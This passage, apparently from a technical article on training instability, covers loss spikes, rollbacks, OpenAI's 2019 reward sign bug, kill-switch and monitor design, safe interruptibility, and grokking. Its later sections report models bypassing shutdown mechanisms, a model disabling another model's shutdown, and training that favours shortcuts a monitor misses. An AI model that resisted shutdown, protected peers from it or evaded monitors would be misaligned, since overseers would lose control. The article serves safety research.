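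They found that rounding was the cause. Just before a language model produces probabilities, it has a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Adam tends to make the average logit drift. This should not matter, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. But most large runs now use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the numbers around 300 are 2 apart, so logits of 300 and 300.9 both become 300. The second token should have been 2.5 times as probable as the first, but rounding makes them equally probable.

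To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, far more than is usual for that size, and varied the precision of the last layer. Runs at the lowest precision failed first, and runs at standard mixed precision failed later. All five runs with 32-bit numbers stayed stable. Chen and colleagues call these failures time bombs, because a run can look healthy for most of its length and then get steadily worse. Going back 100 steps would not help much, because the drift would already be far advanced at that point.

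Z-loss, a remedy Google introduced with PaLM, counteracts this drift. It adds a small penalty to the loss, 0.0001 × (ln Z)², where Z is the sum of e^logit over all possible tokens. The penalty is smallest when Z is 1, so it discourages the logits from drifting together in either direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it prevented the time bombs and kept the rounding errors small. But these runs used a learning rate of 0.1, more than 800 times OPT-175B's planned maximum. Although small models tolerate higher rates than large ones, the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to large models under normal settings.

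PaLM's test doesn't fully rule out the data as a cause. Zhang and colleagues left out several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, after finding that those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, say that spikes usually come from a patch of bad data, though the batch just before a spike tends to look normal and the trouble often starts many steps earlier. Their main example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Trial runs with 104 billion weights kept diverging. For the real run, the team switched from FP16 to bfloat16, cleaned the data and added a normalization layer, and the loss spiked only once. Because the team made all three changes at once, we can't tell how much the cleaning contributed.

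### Waiting or rolling back

A rollback throws away good learning along with bad, so engineers first consider whether the loss will recover by itself. Bekman and Foreman sort spikes by whether the loss recovers quickly, slowly or never fully. A run can also diverge without a spike, when the loss stops falling and begins to climb.

Quick recoveries need no action. Slow ones are harder to judge, because at first the loss looks much the same whether or not it will recover. One of the trial runs for BLOOM took about 2,000 steps to return to its previous loss and then continued normally, but the team found that most of its large spikes did not recover. The size of a spike is not a reliable guide to whether the loss will recover either. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, a report on training an open model with 32 billion weights, describes a series of harmless spikes followed by one that was small in absolute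 terms, after which the loss stayed higher. Skipping the step that caused it and trying a different optimizer did not solve the problem, so the engineers decided on more drastic changes.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives the most detailed figures. The largest model has 375 billion weights. The developers count a spike as starting when the loss is more than five typical fluctuations above the median of recent steps, and as ending once it has stayed less than two fluctuations above the median for three steps. In the first phase of the largest model's pretraining, half the spikes in the final version of the run lasted four steps or fewer. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In a much longer spike, which began at step 84,114, the loss rose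 from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began, and the run went back to step 82,001.

As a first response, an automatic monitor read the latest losses every 30 minutes and restarted the run if 10 consecutive steps had a loss above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. Requiring 10 high losses in a row kept brief jumps from triggering a restart. The monitor then loaded the last checkpoint before the trouble, which was at most 250 steps back. These loss limits suit a run whose normal loss is about 0.9, and engineers have to reset them when the normal level changes.

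The developers had little chance of acting earlier. They checked whether the size of the gradient predicted a spike and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when an unusually large gradient nearly doubled the odds. Those steps are so close to the spike that the large gradient may be part of it.

Sometimes resuming from the latest checkpoint did not work. At about step 199,555 the loss jumped to roughly 18, some 20 times its normal level, and the run went back to the checkpoint from step 199,500. Six of the ten attempts to resume reached step 199,538, and in five of those six the loss spiked there or within the next four steps. An engineer then went back further, to step 196,000, and the replay passed the same point without a spike. The run had trouble again around step 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got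 it past the problem.

These replays resemble PaLM's control test, except that the engineers relied on a change in the model's state instead of skipping data. If every calculation had come out exactly as before, the replay from step 196,000 would have reached the same state and spiked again. Small rounding differences that grew over 3,500 steps may have led the weights along a slightly different path. A checkpoint saved 55 steps before a spike can already contain the problem, even though its loss is normal.

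The developers deliberately let the monitor resume from the same checkpoint any number of times, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is bad. The largest model needed 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps during pretraining, 35 of them after a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

Rollbacks also make the published loss curve show fewer spikes than the run had. The first phase had 267 spikes, counting a spike again each time it recurred in a replay. Of these, 184 were on stretches that the developers later discarded, so the curve that leads to the finished model includes only the other 83.

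### Newer models and better prevention

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, without any rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. In 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported no loss spikes in the pretraining of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot used a modified optimizer called MuonClip. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that MuonClip prevents excessive attention scores. If the highest score in part of the network exceeds a limit after an update, the optimizer shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys there. Kimi K2's run is good evidence that training with MuonClip can be stable at that scale, but Moonshot did not train a second full-size model without it for comparison.

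*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. The spikes came back during training, and simple rollbacks stopped them only temporarily. Like many large models, these consist of experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The spikes always occurred alongside extreme activations in the experts, and the routing seemed to make these activations worse.

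DeepSeek found two remedies. The first limits certain activations inside the experts to between −10 and 10. The second, which DeepSeek calls anticipatory routing, changes which version of the weights chooses the experts. Normally the same version chooses the experts and performs the calculation. With anticipatory routing, a version from some steps earlier makes the choice, so the latest update cannot immediately change where the tokens go. Because this slows training by about 20%, the software uses it only after detecting a spike. It rolls back a short distance, trains with anticipatory routing for a while and then returns to normal training. Unlike PaLM's skipping of batches, this changes how the model trains through the unstable period. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation of why either remedy works.

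*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another model built from experts, traces most of its spikes to rounding and extreme activations. When two experts have nearly equal scores for a token, rounding to bfloat16 can make the scores identical and change which expert the router picks. The developers started limiting activations mid-run, after spikes had appeared. The loss rose briefly, then dropped below that of a run without the limit. That comparison makes the evidence for this remedy some of the clearest for any tried on these newer models.

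The learning rate also matters. Five of the six K2-Horizon models were trained at the maximum rate throughout pretraining, and their loss spikes continued to the end. Depending on the model, between 43% and 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run. For the smallest model, whose rate declined gradually, the figure was 91%. The developers suspect that the constant rate caused the spikes to continue, but the smallest model also differed in size and length of training, which could also explain the difference. Some training at a constant rate was fairly stable. The model with 32 billion weights needed only about 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the largest model in its first phase.

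Developers who watch only the loss also miss some disturbances. During a later stage of training, one K2-Horizon model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about 28 percentage points with no spike in the loss. The score had recovered by the next checkpoint the developers tested.

### Instability in reinforcement learning

An RL run can fail without anything like a loss spike. When the developers of K2-Horizon used RL to train their smallest model, which has 0.9 billion weights, on mathematics problems, its entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the model produces nearly the same attempt every time.

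Methods such as GRPO stop learning when all the attempts at a problem are the same. They reinforce the attempts that score above the average for their problem, and identical attempts all get the average score. The average reward may still look steady, or even good, if the repeated answer is right on many problems.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores the variety, but the same training would probably remove it again. The K2-Horizon team changed the training instead, alternating between mathematics and programming in four stages.

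## OpenAI's 2019 sign error: a run nobody stopped, and what a kill switch needs

In RL, a bug can train a model to do the opposite of what its developers want without disrupting the training process. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, and the run finished because the people who could have stopped it were asleep. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the incident in one paragraph of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

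The team was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation. GPT-2 then wrote about 2 million continuations of 24 tokens each, and RL made high-scoring ones more likely.

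While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The workers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its attitude was positive, so the reward model scored it very low. The bug turned those scores into very high rewards, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

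### Why the text stayed fluent

A flipped reward usually produces gibberish, which is at least easy to recognize. This one produced good English because of a second term in the reward. For each continuation, the program calculated

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 22,000 times as likely, ln(π / ρ) is about 10. The logarithm can be in the hundreds for nonsense that the original model would almost never have written. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary language. One model that the team trained without it wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

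Reversing the sign of the whole reward gives −r + β × ln(π / ρ). The penalty has become a bonus for straying from ordinary language, so the model learns to write nonsense. But the bug also flipped the penalty's own sign, and the two reversals of the penalty cancel out:

−(r + β × ln(π / ρ)) = −r − β × ln(π / ρ)

The table applies the three formulas to invented scores, with β at 0.1.

| Continuation | r | ln(π / ρ) | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Reward with the bug |
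|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, fluent | 2 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Explicit, fluent | −2 | 10 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 200 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

Cheerful text earns the most under the intended reward, gibberish under the simple reversal, and explicit text under the bug. Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible model under the intended reward. It multiplies the original model's probability for each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the bug, the factor becomes e^(−r/β). Both formulas start from the original model's probabilities, so both models write English.

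A chart of the average reward would not have revealed the error, because the program calculated the reward with the wrong sign and the average would have climbed just as it does in a successful run.

### The Andon cord

Ziegler and colleagues discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would let any of the workers rating the text stop the training. Toyota installed the cord along its assembly lines. A worker who sees a defect pulls it to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time.

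These workers were well placed to notice. In runs that collected ratings during training, workers typically returned their ratings about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). But the rating form only asked which of four continuations was best, so workers had no way to report that all four were unacceptable. Choosing among four obscene continuations produced the same kind of data as choosing among four cheerful ones.

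The software for these runs did have one automatic pause, which held up training whenever fewer ratings had arrived than the schedule required. It would have stopped the run if all the workers had quit, but training continued as long as they kept ranking the obscene text.

### The parts of an emergency stop

An emergency stop needs five parts: a signal that changes when something goes wrong, a threshold for how much change is too much, a person or program with the authority to act without asking anyone else, a mechanism that halts the work, and a check that the work has halted. The 2019 run had some of these parts, but nothing connected them.

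| Part | In the 2019 run | With an Andon cord |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The text that the workers read | The same text |
| Threshold | None | A worker's judgement that the text is unacceptable |
| Authority | The developers, who were asleep | Any worker |
| Mechanism | A command to end the program, which nobody gave | A button that gives the command |
| Check | None | Confirmation that the weights have stopped changing |

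A check that a stop command has worked is easy to leave out, because the command normally works. Argonne's watchdog program includes one, and forces a job to end if the first request fails. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026, the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm.

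### Early stopping, watchdog timers and people

Developers already use several kinds of automatic stop, most of them designed for ordinary faults. Early stopping ends a run when a score on data outside the training set has not improved for a chosen number of checks. Developers usually use it to save computing power and to keep a model from memorizing its training data. It would not have stopped the 2019 run if the score had come from the flipped reward, because that score was improving.

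The team already had a measurement that did not depend on the faulty code and could have been used to stop the run early. The team regularly showed workers two continuations from the original model and two from the model in training, and recorded which model wrote the one they preferred. A model that writes only explicit text should lose nearly all of these comparisons, whatever sign the code gives the reward. The team used the results to estimate the run's progress, but not to trigger a stop.

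A watchdog timer like Argonne's detects a job that has stopped producing output. It would have let the 2019 run continue all night, because the run was still training steadily, though toward the wrong goal.

People can recognize a problem that nobody thought to specify. No one at OpenAI had written a test for sudden obscenity, but any worker reading the text could have seen that something was wrong. However, people are slow, need sleep and may hesitate to halt an expensive job that belongs to someone else. A program is better at catching a fault within seconds if its developers have defined the fault in advance. A program can therefore monitor the numbers continuously, while a person reads samples of the text and has the power to stop the run.

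### False alarms and missed alarms

Any threshold has to balance the risk of stopping healthy runs against the risk of missing faulty ones. Suppose the program checks the team's latest 20 comparisons and stops the run if the model in training has won too few of them.

A model exactly as good as the original has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. We can assume a faulty model still wins 20% of comparisons, because the ratings are noisy. When two workers rated the same four continuations for tone, they agreed on the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The team's runs had about 2,000 updates, so checking every 20 updates gives about 100 checks per run.

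| Stop if the model wins at most | False alarms per healthy run | Chance of missing the fault at one check | Average number of checks until the fault stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.02 | 79% | 4.9 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.6 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 6 of 20 | 5.8 | 9% | 1.1 |

False alarms are more of a problem when real faults are rare. If one run in 50 has such a bug, a limit of 4 wins produces about 29 false alarms for each real one. Engineers who find nothing wrong 29 times out of 30 will probably start to ignore the alarm. With a limit of 2 wins, about half the alarms are real.

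For a bug like the one in 2019, the limit of 2 is the better choice even though most checks miss the fault. The fault persists, so each new check is another chance to catch it. Stopping after five checks instead of two means about 60 more bad updates, which a rollback can undo. The same limit would be a bad choice for detecting whether a model in an RL run has broken out of its sandbox. An escape may do immediate damage that a rollback can't reverse, so it is worth accepting many false alarms to catch the first sign.

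Using more comparisons per check makes both errors less likely. With 100 comparisons and a limit of 35 wins, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss are each below 0.2%. But this takes five times as many ratings, which means either paying for more of them or waiting longer to collect them.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

The stopping mechanism can also break. When it does, a fail-open design lets the work continue, and a fail-closed design halts it. The air brakes on a train are fail-closed, because air pressure keeps them released and a burst hose makes them grip.

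The simplest emergency stop for a training run is fail-open. A monitoring program sends a message to stop the run, so if the monitor crashes or the message gets lost, training continues. In a fail-closed design, the monitor instead sends permission to continue, say, every minute, and the training machines halt if that permission is more than three minutes late. The pause for missing ratings in OpenAI's software worked this way, although it was meant to keep the reward model supplied with data.

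Fail-closed designs waste some computing time. Suppose the monitor breaks once a month and the run halts for the 10 minutes it takes to restart the monitor. On a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, like the one that trained Llama 3 405B, that wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours. That cluster already had about 230 unexpected interruptions a month, so one more would hardly matter. The loss grows if many monitors can each halt the run. If ten independent monitors each work 99.9% of the time, all ten work at the same time only 99% of the time, and the run loses about seven hours a month.

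A developer might reasonably use both designs in the same run. A monitor for loss spikes can be fail-open, because if it fails for 10 minutes, engineers can find any spike afterwards and roll back. A monitor for attempts to leave the sandbox protects against harm outside the run, so it should be fail-closed. Neither design helps when the monitor is working but measures the wrong thing. In the 2019 run, for example, a monitor that read the flipped reward would have sent permission to continue every minute until morning.

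### What an interruption does to a learner

All these stops act on a training program from outside, but in reinforcement learning an agent can also learn from being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the real difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. OpenAI's experience in 2019 and 2026 suggests that installing a working switch is harder than this implies, but the training problem is also real.

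Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, introduce the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns make outside work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

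Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of numbers called Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every action, the program updates one entry:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

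Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, the program looks up the best action available in the next state, even if the agent then does something else. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forces it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states and two actions, a and b. In state 1, b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while a earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, a earns 1 again and b earns nothing. The operator interrupts the agent only in state 2, forcing it to take b half the time. In this example, γ is 0.5.

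Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2. Staying in state 1 and always taking b is worth 0.9 times as much, or 1.8, so the agent should choose a.

In the update for action a in state 1, the part in square brackets is the value that the estimate moves towards. Q-learning uses the best action in state 2, which is a, worth 2, so the brackets contain 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The operator's interruptions do not enter the calculation. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is the forced b half the time. That action earns nothing at once and is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the brackets then contain at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The average of the two cases is at most 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so with Sarsa the agent learns to take b and stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

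Sarsa's estimate is accurate if the interruptions continue, because the agent then earns more by avoiding state 2. The remedy is to change the update so that, when the operator forces an action, the program calculates the update with an action the agent would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

### The conditions of the theorem

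Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not permanently distort what it learns. When the operator leaves it alone, its choices must eventually become as good as those of the best agent that never expects an interruption. They prove that Q-learning has this property under several conditions.

The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning rate for each entry in the table must shrink, but slowly enough that learning never stops. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own choices gradually settle on the action with the highest estimate.

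The last condition is awkward for an emergency stop because it requires the button to fail sometimes. If the operator succeeded in interrupting the agent every time it reached state 2, the agent would never take action a there and could not learn its value. The chance that a press takes effect must therefore start below 100% and approach it only gradually. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is 1 − c / ln t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, a press would still have about a 7% chance of failing after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures less frequent, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule could work.

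They also assume that the reward is correct. With the flipped reward from the 2019 bug, a safely interruptible agent would return to the worst behaviour when the operator released the button. Their result keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but someone still has to correct a reward that was wrong from the start.

### Why the theorem does not cover language models

RL on language models does not meet these conditions. GPT-2 chose from 50,257 tokens at each of 24 positions, which allows about 10^113 continuations of a single passage. The whole run covered 2 million continuations. A model can't try every one even once, so it has to generalize from the few it does try.

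The learning method is different too. OpenAI's 2019 run used PPO, and many newer runs use GRPO. Both are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and learn mainly from the model's own recent attempts. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for RL agents, groups policy gradients with Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be fixed with a simple modification.

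What a language model learns depends partly on how the training program scores attempts that a monitor has cut short. Suppose a forbidden shortcut always passes the automatic check, and the monitor halts half the attempts that use it. If the program gives halted attempts a score of zero, the shortcut scores 0.5 on average, and training favours versions of it that the monitor misses. If the program deletes the halted attempts, the remaining ones all score 1, so training reinforces the shortcut as if the monitor didn't exist. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

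Stopping the whole run between two updates, by contrast, does not lower any attempt's score, and the resumed run starts from the same weights. The hardware failures and rollbacks in the earlier cases therefore did not directly train the models to avoid being stopped. A language model could still learn some tendency to resist shutdown from its pretraining text or from RL that rewards it for finishing tasks despite obstacles.

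*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that already has preferences and can leave a shutdown button alone, or raise or lower the chance that someone presses it. Suppose the agent values the future at 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. Reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 10% raises the expected value from 5 to 9, so the agent interferes. Thornley proves the general result under six assumptions. One is that the agent cares only about the results, not whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies reject this assumption. Q-learning avoids the problem differently, by leaving interruptions out of its estimates, so preventing one does not increase the expected reward.

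Experiments on whether finished models resist shutdown have had mixed results. According to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, the research group Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was making a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main goal. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that the tests involved no significant harm, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

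That reply does not cover a later result. In April 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* described experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. In one, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of positive interactions with. The researchers' prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task.

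## A network that learned modular addition: why the loss does not show what was learned

Developers could decide more easily when to stop a training run, or how far to roll it back, if they could see what a half-trained model had learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) managed this almost completely for one very small network. They worked out how the network adds two numbers, then went back through the training run to see when that method had formed. Much of it formed while the usual test results showed no improvement.

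The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum modulo 113, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 30, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network is a transformer, the same type as a large language model, but it has only one layer and about 227,000 weights. Llama 3 405B has nearly two million times as many weights. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data. The run lasted 40,000 epochs.

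The network soon got every training pair right, but only by memorizing them. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose quickly to almost 100% after about 10,000. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had already reported such delays on small datasets and named the phenomenon. Early stopping would normally have ended this run long before the network learned to add.

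### How the network adds

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed around a circle, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. The network does this on five circles at once. On each circle, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. Nanda and colleagues call these values the key frequencies. In the formulas below, w stands for 2πk/113, so the number a sits at the angle w × a.

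The network first converts each input into a list of 128 numbers, which encodes the sine and cosine of its angle on each circle. Its middle part then combines the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

These two values give the position of the sum on the circle. The last part of the network uses them to score every possible answer c:

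cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network adds up each possible answer's scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the largest total.

To add 100 and 30 on the circle with k = 14, start with their angles. 100 is at 140.2°, with a cosine of −0.77 and a sine of 0.64, and 30 is at 258.1°, with a cosine of −0.21 and a sine of −0.98. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, (−0.77 × −0.21) − (0.64 × −0.98) = 0.79, and the second gives its sine, 0.62. The angle with that cosine and sine is 38.2°, the position of 17.

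One circle is not enough to identify 17, because 9 and 25 are right next to it on that circle and score almost as well. On the other circles, 9 and 25 are in different places. The table counts all five circles equally, which simplifies what the network does.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 14 only | Total over five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
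| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 16 or 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

No wrong answer has a total above 2.59, so the correct one wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the trained network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. The explanation is still imperfect, because 79 of the 512 neurons in the middle part do not closely follow a single frequency.

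### Three phases behind a flat test curve

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the mechanism had developed at any point in the run. They built two such measures, which they call progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss recalculated with only the five frequencies kept in the network's scores. It is low if the mechanism alone is enough to produce the right answers. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with just those five frequencies removed. It is low as long as memorized answers are enough, and it rises when the network starts to depend on the mechanism.

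| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one calculation. This one formed over 8,000 epochs while both the training loss and the test loss stayed flat. A test that counted only right and wrong answers might have missed small improvements, but the test loss would have fallen with even a modest rise in the probability of the right answer. It stayed flat because the memorized answers were still distorting the network's output on unseen pairs.

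Weight decay, a small pull towards zero that the optimizer applies to every weight at every update, eventually removed the memorized answers. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours the circuit once both give the right answers on the training pairs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to handle unseen pairs.

A developer who wanted to remove this network's ability to add might roll it back to epoch 9,000 because it still failed the test there. But that checkpoint would already contain a well-developed circuit, so the ability would soon return if training continued the same way. K2-Horizon's engineers had a similar problem with loss spikes, because a checkpoint with a normal loss already contained the cause of the next spike.

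Nobody could have used the two progress measures during training to foresee the sudden improvement, because calculating them required the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by decoding the finished network. They then applied the measures to earlier versions of the network. They also say they have no general way to predict when a sudden improvement will come.

Language models show similar patterns. In one experiment, the circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in the model's factual knowledge, and its performance improved rapidly afterwards. In another, models learned to continue repeated sequences during a short window, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the overall loss showed only a small bump. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds that in nearly all such studies, researchers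 identified the internal change only after training and then looked for it in saved checkpoints. No one has shown that the quantitative results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### A different algorithm for the same task

Researchers who decode one network may not be able to reuse its progress measures on the next, because the next may have learned a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and it learned the method described above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input. That network also arranged the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently, using a method they call the Pizza.

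The Pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. In general, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Its score for an answer c is

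|cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish them. The network compensates by using several circles. With only one, it answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

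When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. An investigator who expected a Clock would have found the familiar circles and a formula that fitted fairly well, and could easily have looked no further. Other networks learned several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, or placed the numbers on lines and more complicated curves. The networks all learned the same task from the same examples, and the differences between them came from small changes to their design and starting weights.

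### Why larger models are harder to decode

Most neurons in the modular addition network handle a single frequency, whereas a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

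Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read how active a concept is, the network multiplies the neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's direction and adds the results. When only the first concept is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. When the first two are active together, they interfere, and their readings are only 0.5 each. The scheme works well if concepts seldom occur together. However, a researcher who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of concepts, and has to find the directions before studying them separately.

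A harder problem is that nobody has a list of what to look for. Nanda and colleagues knew the task, could test every possible input and had mathematics suited to the task. Even in a small network, the wrong tool can make structure look like disorder. Researchers studying networks that multiply modulo a prime number found a dense mixture of frequencies and concluded that the networks used a less interpretable algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these researchers had used a transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition.

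It does this with a kind of logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. The structure was already there, but a researcher had to guess what kind of structure it was. Nobody knows the right transform for whatever a language model learns about flattery or its graders.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find the directions without being told what they mean. It takes the activations at one place in a model and rewrites them as a sum:

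activations ≈ b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + ...

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f gives its strength on the current token. The vector b is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to the real activations with only a few features active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name the feature.

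In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders on two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The smaller model has 160 million weights, and each layer passes on 768 numbers per token. The autoencoder rewrites these numbers using 49,152 possible features, of which at most 32 can be active on any token.

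An autoencoder describes one version of a model, but a training run produces thousands of versions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that an autoencoder fitted to the output weights of Pythia-160M's final checkpoint fails on early checkpoints. Fitting a new autoencoder to each checkpoint solves that problem, but the features can't then be matched by number, since feature 500 in one autoencoder has no connection with feature 500 in the next.

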